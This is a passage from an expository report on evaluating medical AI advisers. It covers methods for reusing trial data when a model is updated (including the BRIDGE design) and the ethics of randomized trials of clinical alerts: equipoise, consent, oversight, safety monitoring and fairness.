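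Their main addition is counterfactual correctness, the assumption that a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as a wrong one would have. This partly limits what the outcomes could be for patients whom no trialed model flagged. If the new model flags such a patient, the outcome is no worse than without a flag if the patient has the disease, and no better if the patient is healthy.

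Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Dane County court data, with simulated judges and outcomes. In the simulated trial, judges received an alert for defendants who scored above 3 on the six-point risk scale (28% of them). The new rule lowered the threshold to scores above 1 (80%). On an outcome scale from 0 to 1, the bounds for the new rule ran from 0.43 to 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. These bounds were 0.33 wide, compared with 0.70 under Chen and Oberst's method. For a retrained model that flagged 46% of defendants, the widths were 0.12 and 0.36, respectively. The simulated judges followed precise models more, as the method assumes, so the experiment shows how much the assumptions narrow the range if they are true but doesn't test whether they are.

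Assuming that correct alerts don't raise mortality and false alarms don't lower it narrows the range of possible deaths less when most of the extra alerts are false. Suppose a new version of the ECG reader flags 500 patients whom no trialed version flagged, and 100 of them have structural heart disease. Without a flag, 10 of those 100 and 8 of the other 400 would die. With the flag, between 0 and 10 of the 100 would die, and between 8 and 400 of the others. The range for all 500 is therefore 8 to 410 deaths, not much narrower than the 0 to 500 possible without the assumption. If all 500 had the disease and the same 10% risk of death without a flag, the range would be 0 to 50.

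The method also requires the correct answer for every patient in the trial, and the model's prediction must not change that answer. The ECG reader can meet both requirements, but only if the hospital gives every trial patient an echocardiogram. The method doesn't work for the mortality alert, because doctors who act on a flag can change whether the patient dies.

Even without a trial, records from before a hospital had any AI amount to a control group in which nobody had an alert. In the simulation, such records alone gave a width of 0.14 for a rule that flagged few defendants and 0.45 for one that flagged many. These estimates avoid the difficulty with the sepsis models because no doctor chose who would get an alert. But they depend heavily on counterfactual correctness, which can't be tested using records without alerts.

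### Enrolling only the patients on whom two models disagree

Old data can be combined with a smaller new trial. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a design called BRIDGE for cases where a model has passed through a trial and its developers have since updated it. Investigators run the new model on the old trial's patients and keep those whom both models call high-risk. They then enrol and randomize new patients whom only the new model calls high-risk. The overall effect is a weighted average:

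effect = c × (effect in patients both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients only the new model flags)

where c is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flagged. In the invented hospital, the alert saved 10 lives per 100 flagged patients. If c is 60% and a new trial finds that the alert saves 4 lives per 100 among the newly flagged, the new version saves 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 per 100. If the old trial was as large as the new one would have been and used the same odds, the new trial needs only a share 1 − c of the usual patients. For the invented hospital that means 157 flagged patients instead of 392.

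Nercessian and colleagues measured how much real models overlap in the 5% of patients they score highest. The breast cancer model Mirai shared 46.6% of its high-risk mammograms with its developers' earlier model, but only 2.5% with a model trained to copy radiologists' ratings of breast density. Two heart-risk models for ECGs, trained to predict the same outcome, overlapped by 49.6%, and two sepsis models by 64.8%. The saving is therefore large for a routine update but negligible when the new model predicts something else.

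A simulated trial offered extra MRI scans to women whom Mirai rated as high-risk, to test whether this reduces advanced cancers within three years. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women to reach 80% power. Reusing data from 9,503 women in a completed trial of the earlier model would cut enrolment by 46.6% and save about $2.85 million in scans, with the same power.

Their checklist covers four kinds of consistency between the two trials:

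- Population: the same eligibility rules, similar patients and a stable rate of disease.
- Outcome: identical definitions and methods of measurement.
- Intervention: similar care after a high-risk result.
- Implementation: clinicians comply with the model in both trials, and staff measure its inputs in the same way.

Drift can break these conditions without any change to the model. Nercessian and colleagues imagine that more high-risk women start taking tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer. Breast cancer would then be less common than in the old trial, and the trial's data would no longer represent current patients.

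Compliance is the hardest condition for an AI adviser to meet. BRIDGE assumes that two patients with the same prediction receive the same care, whichever model made it. This is plausible in the MRI trial, because the protocol randomizes the scan itself and the investigators arrange it. But clinicians can ignore an AI adviser, as they often did in the Kenyan trial. If a new version raises more false alarms and clinicians stop following its advice, the old data will overstate its benefit, even for patients whom both versions flag.

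Reusing data from the first trial also carries over its chance errors, and developers are most likely to update a model whose trial succeeded. Suppose the scans have no effect and the first trial found a benefit by chance. A fresh trial would repeat that error about one time in 40, but a trial that reuses 46.6% of the first trial's data would repeat it roughly one time in six. Investigators should therefore report the result for newly enrolled patients separately. They should also check that developers did not train the new model on the old trial's outcomes, since the model might then flag patients because it had learned that they died.

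### What each method assumes

| | Chen and Oberst | Zhang and colleagues | Nercessian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same alert from a better model | Outcome at least as good | At least as good if the alert is right, no better if it is wrong | Same outcome |
| Patients whom only the new model flags | Anything could happen | A correct alert does no harm, a false one no good | Enrolled and randomized |
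| Data needed beyond the old trial | Each model's performance | The correct answer for every trial patient | New patients |
| Result | A range | Usually a narrower range | One estimate with a confidence interval |

All three methods estimate how the new model would have performed in the old trial's setting. If patients or treatments have changed since then, the estimate may no longer apply. Only BRIDGE enrols recent patients, so it is the only one that could detect such a change.

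BRIDGE is the strongest of the three methods for a hospital because it gathers randomized evidence on the patients about whom nothing is known. Its weak point is the assumption about trust, which a hospital can check directly. While randomizing the newly flagged patients, it can keep a small holdout group among those whom both versions flag. If the alert saves fewer of these patients than it did in the old trial, the hospital should not reuse the old data. The bounds are more useful before any new trial begins, when a quick calculation may show that an update cannot be worse than the current version. For an update that only removes alerts, ordinary reweighting is enough if doctors' response to the remaining alerts is unlikely to get worse.

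Manufacturers can already use such evidence in the FDA's predetermined change control plans. These plans let them improve an AI device without a full new submission if they specify in advance what will change and how they will verify it. Nercessian and colleagues suggest using BRIDGE to decide how much new patient data that verification needs. If a plan required verifying only accuracy, a manufacturer could deploy the more accurate model in Chen and Oberst's simulation, even though fewer patients survived with it. A better plan would let the manufacturer move the alert threshold within the range that the original trial covered, but require a randomized comparison before the device alerts clinicians to kinds of patients it had never flagged.

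## The ethics of giving or withholding advice at random

Trials, holdout groups and estimates from old trial data all depend on hiding the advice about some patients because a random draw said so. Many clinicians will feel that this is wrong. Their objection has three steps:

1. The adviser is accurate, so it picks out patients who are in danger.
2. When clinicians receive accurate warnings, patients do better.
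3. A hospital wrongs patients if it could give them something that helps and withholds it at random.

If all three statements are true, a randomized trial of an accurate adviser is unethical.

### Do accurate warnings help?

A hospital can check an adviser's accuracy in a silent trial, and for some advisers accuracy is hardly in doubt. The Yale kidney alert applied the standard definition of acute kidney injury to a blood test. Wilson and colleagues found that only 11 of the 6,030 patients did not have the condition, all because of laboratory errors. Despite this accuracy, patients whose clinicians saw the alert did no better than those whose clinicians did not.

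The ECG alert in Taiwan was far less precise. More than three-quarters of the flagged patients in its control group were still alive after 90 days. But showing the flags reduced deaths, so the less accurate of the two alerts was the one that helped. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) distinguish the claim that a model estimates outcomes accurately from the claim that acting on its scores improves them. The objection treats these two claims as one.

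A defender of kidney alerts could answer that the Yale alert told clinicians the diagnosis but not what to do. *10 tips on how to use dynamic risk assessment and alerts* reports that alerts tied to a bundle of recommended care are associated with better outcomes, even when staff carry out only part of the bundle. But the evidence is mixed. In a British stepped-wedge trial of 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, cited by Wilson and colleagues, hospital stays shortened but mortality did not change. The randomized trial in Nanjing of an alert with a care bundle found no improvement in outcomes.

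Some accurate warnings help and others don't, and their accuracy doesn't show which. People who object to a trial because it withholds warnings are assuming that the warnings help, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

### What a hospital owes the control group

The last step of the objection is sound if the hospital knows that the adviser helps. *The ethics of clinical trials* describes the general worry that patients should receive the best *proven* care and randomization may deny it to them. In the Taiwanese trial, the flagged control patients did worse than those whose doctors received the alert, but nobody could have known this beforehand.

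It also matters what care the control patients would have had without the trial. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), the main guidance on trials that randomize groups, says that researchers must not deprive a control group of effective care that it would otherwise have received. A hospital that hides flags from a holdout group after adopting the adviser needs a better reason than one that has never used it, because only the first takes something away from its control patients. This is especially so if a trial has already shown a benefit.

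Withholding the adviser still needs justification in a stepped-wedge trial, where everyone eventually gets it. Weijer and colleagues say that providing effective care later does not justify withholding it in the meantime.

### Equipoise

The usual justification for randomizing patients is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which option is better. Whose uncertainty counts is disputed. Robertson and colleagues distinguish theoretical equipoise, where the individual investigator is uncertain, from clinical equipoise, where expert clinicians honestly disagree. According to *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials*, Benjamin Freedman, who introduced the concept, made the same distinction between one clinician's uncertainty and that of a community of clinicians.

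The difference between personal uncertainty and clinical equipoise matters for AI advisers because people who work with them often become convinced that they help. In a survey during the 2025 study of AI Consult, Korom and colleagues found that every responding clinician with the tool thought it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. Yet patients reported similar results whether or not their clinicians had the tool. If each doctor had to be personally uncertain, such enthusiasm would make a trial impossible. Under clinical equipoise, a convinced doctor can take part because informed colleagues still disagree.

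Existing adoption is weak evidence of benefit too. Wilson and colleagues note that many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service introduced kidney alerts before there was definitive evidence that they helped patients. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a report by Angus, Khera and colleagues of a 2025 meeting convened by the journal *JAMA*, suggests that advisers built into record systems spread so easily because some fall outside the remit of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and switching one on may seem cheap.

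Equipoise should end when trials at hospitals like the one deciding show a clear improvement in patients' outcomes. The Taiwanese hospital would now find it hard to justify withholding its ECG alerts for half its patients. A hospital in another country, with different doctors and a different threshold for ordering tests, could still reasonably run its own trial, since the Taiwanese confidence interval only just excluded no effect.

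Experts can also agree that an alert helps flagged patients but disagree about whether to install it, because every alert takes time that a clinician could have spent on someone else. Weijer and colleagues point out that trials of health services affect many people, so the relevant evidence may include more than the effects on individual participants.

Equipoise does not require believing that both options are equally likely to be better. Some critics say that adaptive trials break equipoise once the assignment odds shift toward one option. Robertson and colleagues answer that this criticism mistakenly treats the assignment odds as one person's beliefs and equipoise as an equal balance of probabilities. The concept has other critics, and *What do we talk about when we talk about “equipoise”* leaves open whether a different ethical framework should replace it.

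### Deployment as an experiment without a control group

A hospital that shows every flag without running a trial also exposes patients to something unproven, and it has no way of learning the result. In *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (BMJ, 2021), F. Perry Wilson, who led the Yale trials, writes that a hospital may be able to use an alert on everyone with no real oversight, while researchers who want to test the same alert may not get permission.

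The hypothetical hospital can compare the two courses. Suppose it expects to use its alert for five years, covering 50,000 admissions, and the alert either prevents or causes one death per 100 admissions. The table counts deaths relative to never having the alert. In the trial, the hospital randomly assigns 7,340 patients in equal numbers to have the alert or not, then adopts whichever worked better.

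| | If the alert helps | If the alert harms |
|---|---|---|
| Show all flags at once | 500 fewer deaths | 500 more deaths |
| Run a trial first | 463 fewer deaths | 37 more deaths |

Skipping the trial saves 37 lives if the alert helps and loses 463 if it harms patients. For the hospital's own patients, skipping is therefore better only if managers are more than about 93% sure that the alert helps. The trial looks less attractive if the hospital would discard any alert without a statistically significant benefit, because it would then discard a useful alert one time in five. The break-even point would fall to about 79%. Given how the kidney alerts turned out, few people could honestly claim even 79% confidence in a new adviser.

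Staff are unlikely to notice the harm themselves. After the Yale trial, the researchers read the records of every trial patient who had died at the two hospitals where the alert group did worse. Wilson writes that the causes were ordinary, such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis. The excess deaths were visible only in comparison with the control group. Rescues, such as the Kenyan clinician hearing a baby's heart defect after a yellow alert, are much easier to see and remember than a patient's deterioration while a doctor was dealing with a false alarm.

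The best argument against randomizing is that some benefits are too obvious to need a trial. If software warns that a patient has a recorded allergy to the drug on the screen, the danger is well known and the doctor can choose another drug. A trial that withheld the warning from some patients would expose them to severe reactions and teach us very little. But this argument works only when the effect is large and few steps separate the warning from the benefit. A risk score for death or sepsis leaves the doctor to decide what is wrong and what to do about it, and its plausible benefit is at most about one death prevented per 100 admissions, which is too small to notice without counting deaths.

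Angus and colleagues are sceptical of randomized trials for a more practical reason. They consider trials, at least as researchers now run them, impractical as the default because developers produce tools so quickly and each tool works so differently from one setting to another. They want hospitals to have the training, standards and money to measure effects while a tool is in use, for instance by introducing it to groups of sites in random order or by using an interrupted time series. They also suggest trials built into the record system, like Yale's, and note that insurers and other industries routinely run quick randomized comparisons of their own software.

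The complaint about speed from Angus and colleagues is fair, but of the two methods they offer for measuring effects during use, the interrupted time series is weaker because it works only if the old trend would have continued. Where the software can easily make a random draw, the hospital has little reason to choose the weaker design. Angus and colleagues also expect that, as benefits become established, not using an AI tool may come to count as unethical or as malpractice. That makes early trials more urgent, because hospitals that adopt a tool out of fear of lawsuits will be unwilling to withhold it later.

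### Consent and minimal risk in the Yale trial

A trial normally needs each participant's informed consent. The Yale researchers asked two ethics boards to waive it, and Wilson lists the three conditions they had to meet:

- The alert must not infringe patients' rights or welfare. The researchers could think of no way in which telling a doctor the diagnosis would do so.
- The trial must be infeasible with consent. Researchers could hardly tell control patients that they had a kidney injury and then ask them not to mention it to their doctors.
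- The alert must pose no more than minimal risk. It only brought together data already in the record, and the tests it suggested were low-risk ones such as urinalysis.

Wilson told Coons, who covered the case for Relias Media, that one question the boards discussed was whether an inexperienced intern might react badly to the alert. The boards were reassured because the alert gave no new information and prescribed no treatment.

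The argument that consent was infeasible is strong but not conclusive. Researchers could have asked patients for consent on admission, before anyone knew who would have a kidney injury, so asking would not have alerted control patients to an injury. But about 15% of hospital patients develop the condition, so researchers would have had to approach some 40,000 people to enrol 6,030. Many of the sickest could not have answered, and about a third of the trial's patients were in intensive care when the software enrolled them.

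The argument for minimal risk was weaker because it was based on the alert's content, while any risk came from what clinicians might do after reading it. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a one-fifth reduction in bad outcomes, and an alert that could change care that much could also cause harm.

In the earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, 7.7% of the alert group died, compared with 7.1% of the usual-care group. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but it did not support the idea that the alert could only help.

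Excess deaths then occurred in the two non-teaching hospitals. Wilson writes in his BMJ article, more cautiously than in the trial report, that the assumption of minimal risk may not have held in all cases. Even so, a board can no longer treat an alert as harmless just because it only passes on information.

If alerts pose more than minimal risk, ethics boards cannot waive consent, and asking for consent may make the trial impossible. Even if no trial takes place, the hospital can switch the alert on for everyone without asking anyone. Wilson told Coons that the ethics board still considers most alert trials minimal-risk but wants safeguards. The next trial was to start in teaching hospitals only, pause for a safety analysis halfway through recruitment, and repeat the check in the non-teaching hospitals, with an outside board deciding at each point whether to continue.

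A board should also consider what would happen to patients without the trial. If the hospital is about to show the alert to everyone, randomizing exposes fewer patients to it and adds no risk. If the hospital would not otherwise use the alert, any risk from the alert is due to the trial.

### Who counts as a research subject

When researchers randomize clinicians, the software advises one person and the researchers count what happens to another. Weijer and colleagues treat someone as a research participant if at least one of these is true:

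- The study intends its intervention, or the control condition, for that person.
- The study directly and deliberately changes that person's environment.
- Researchers interact with the person to collect data about them.
- Researchers obtain identifiable private information about the person.

Clinicians who receive an AI adviser meet the first criterion, so researchers must ask for their consent unless a board waives it. Weijer and colleagues add that the consent discussion should cover risks to clinicians' careers, including the chance that the study will expose negligence or incompetence. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged that most of the responses to red alerts they reviewed were unjustified, and an employer might well want to know which clinicians were responsible. Weijer and colleagues would normally keep such data within the research team.

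It is harder to decide whether patients are research participants. Weijer and colleagues argue that patients do not become participants merely because their doctor is in a trial of, for example, a training course, since the doctor must still act in their interests. This reasoning is weaker for an AI adviser. A course changes what doctors know in general, whereas a flag is about one patient and calculated from that patient's record, and a doctor who believes a wrong flag may harm the patient while trying to help. Patients should therefore count as participants when the advice is about them, and so should control patients, who may be worse off without it.

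In practice, whether patients count as research participants often depends on how researchers collect their data. Patients are participants if researchers telephone them, as in Kenya, but may not be if researchers count deaths in anonymous records, even though the risk to them is the same.

Randomizing wards or clinicians does not remove the need for consent, and Weijer and colleagues say it is a mistake to choose the design in the belief that it does. A hospital director can permit the hospital to take part but can't consent for its patients.

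*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 publications that discuss the Statement and identifies 24 gaps in its guidance. For example, researchers disagree about whether a trial may skip consent just to make its conditions more realistic, and about whether a stepped-wedge trial is acceptable once there is evidence that the intervention works. An update to the Statement is in preparation.

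### What written consent cost in Kenya

Penda Health's two studies of AI Consult show how much consent can affect a trial. Korom and colleagues ran the 2025 study as a quality improvement project, with approval from the health ministry, the county and an ethics committee. They used ordinary clinic notes and routine follow-up calls, and could compare nearly 40,000 visits.

The same committee approved the later trial, in which Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from clinical officers before randomizing them and from patients before each consultation. Children aged 12 and over gave assent in addition to a guardian's consent. Patients were told that software using AI would assist clinicians, but not whether their own officer had it.

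Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3%) declined to take part. Another 570 were excluded from the analysis because they saw a clinician who had not consented, bringing the total loss to about 8%. These losses should not have biased the comparison much, because clinicians consented before randomization and patients did not know their group. But clinicians who refuse to join a trial of an AI tool may also be the least likely to follow its advice, so the result may not apply to them.

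The trial excluded patients whose mental state prevented them from consenting, along with those who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival. These patients are the most likely to die or need hospital care, and good or bad advice could matter most for them.

Consent also did not necessarily let patients decide whether AI was used in their consultation. The tool went with the officer, so a patient who declined could presumably still see an officer who was using it, although the patient's data would stay out of the trial. Weijer and colleagues advise researchers to separate the question of AI use from that of data use where they can, and to consider leaflets or posters when a board has waived consent.

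### Research or quality improvement

Hospitals often change their routines without ethics board review and call this quality improvement. Weijer and colleagues define research as systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge. Under this definition, they generally exclude efforts aimed solely at improving a local service, but they include every cluster-randomized trial, including trials of quality improvement.

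Angus and colleagues describe two views of AI deployment, both of which American hospitals currently follow. In the first, installing a tool is part of running a hospital, so checking whether it worked is quality improvement and exempt from research oversight. In the second, the hospital is acting under uncertainty and wants knowledge that will help future patients, so the check is research even if it is also quality improvement.

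Calling a study quality improvement does little to settle whether it is research. Korom and colleagues' study was called quality improvement, but it was research by Weijer and colleagues' definition. It compared groups of clinicians and had ethics approval, and its findings were published for other health systems to use.

The dividing line also gives hospitals an incentive to skip the trial. The invented hospital may need nobody's approval to show its flags for all 10,000 patients, but it may need a full ethics review to show them for a random 5,000 and compare deaths, even though fewer patients would be exposed to the unproven alert. In Kenya, the medical-device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so without the trial, the tool might never have had an ethics committee's review.

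Oversight would make more sense if it depended on the risk to patients. A new AI adviser that could change treatment would get a review whether or not anyone planned to randomize its use, and randomizing would add only questions about consent and privacy. Weijer and colleagues support lighter review for low-risk trials, but Angus and colleagues warn that any reviewing body may lack the expertise to judge AI.

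### Who watches for harm

Large trials usually have a data and safety monitoring board, made up of outside experts who see the results while the trial is running. Yale's board reviewed the data four times, including one formal analysis halfway through recruitment. The guidelines called for stopping the trial if the P value was 0.001 or less for benefit, or 0.005 or less for harm. The threshold for harm was rightly easier to reach, since patients lose more when a harmful trial continues than when a successful one runs on for a few months.

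The board still missed the possible harm. When it did its formal analysis, the two non-teaching hospitals had not yet enrolled anyone, and none of its analyses separated the hospitals. Over the whole trial, 8.9% of patients died in each group. In the non-teaching hospitals, the P value was 0.003 for deaths, which would have met the threshold for harm, and 0.006 for the trial's main outcome, which would have narrowly missed it.

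Checking each hospital separately creates more chances of a false alarm. If an alert is useless but harmless, a single round of checks across six hospitals at a threshold of 0.005 has at most about a 3% chance of wrongly signaling harm in any of them. That risk is acceptable because the board can respond by pausing in one hospital and looking more closely.

An adviser that helps patients overall can still harm a subgroup. Suppose the invented alert saves 120 patients with infections, but staff give up too soon on frail patients who are flagged, and 20 more of them die. A board that looked only at the net 100 lives saved would recommend keeping the alert for everyone. The board should name in advance a few groups that the alert could plausibly harm. If one of these groups is harmed, the hospital can turn off the alert for those patients and keep it for the others.

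In their trial in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues had to report every serious adverse event to the monitoring board within 48 hours. The board reviewed safety early, after 1,000 patients, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The researchers set no formal rules for stopping early for benefit, reasoning that the tool advised clinicians and did not manage patients itself.

The investigators also set no safety margin. In a non-inferiority analysis, researchers decide beforehand how much extra harm they would tolerate, and call the tool acceptably safe only if the confidence interval lies entirely below that limit. The trial's interval for the odds ratio of hospitalization or death, calculated after the fact, had an upper bound of 1.94, so the tool would have met a limit of 2 but not 1.5. To rule out a 50% increase with 80% power, a trial would need about 190 such events,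 and this one had 31. At the same event rate, 190 events would require nearly 60,000 patients, even before allowing for clustering.

Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety, yet they call the tool safe in their summary. They base this partly on a case-by-case review in which experts attributed none of the serious events to the tool. But the Yale review of deaths also found nothing unusual, in hospitals where deaths had nearly doubled in the alert group. Reviewers can recognize a bizarre recommendation that injured someone, but they can't tell which of several ordinary deaths would not have happened without the alert.

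### Fairness and low-resource settings

Investigators who have run AI trials are unsure how to choose participants fairly. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* interviewed people involved in trials of AI that screens for diabetic eye disease and found that they were also unsure about consent and the balance of benefit and risk.

One danger is that AI tools will be tested only in wealthy hospitals and used untested everywhere else. Angus and colleagues note that the institutions able to evaluate a tool well may not represent other settings well, and that a poorly equipped institution may not detect the harm a tool does. In the second Yale trial, for example, the ethics board would not extend the study to the non-teaching hospitals. This protected their patients from the study, but nobody learned whether the newer alert was safe for them, and small hospitals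 elsewhere can still buy such alerts.

The opposite danger is that researchers test tools on poor patients because doctors are scarce and almost any help looks like an improvement. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Where doctors are this scarce, patients may also feel less free to refuse. Consent rules and control conditions written for rich countries don't fully address these problems. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* points out that the Ottawa Statement's developers admitted such countries were underrepresented among them.

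The Kenyan trial avoided much of this. Kenyan researchers helped design and run it, Kenyan doctors judged the outcomes, and the tool cost only a few cents per patient, so the clinics could afford to keep it. Its fairness problem is that it included only one private network of urban clinics with regular audits. Public and rural clinics have fewer safeguards against bad advice and more to gain from good advice, so they have the strongest claim to their own trial before anyone installs the tool there.
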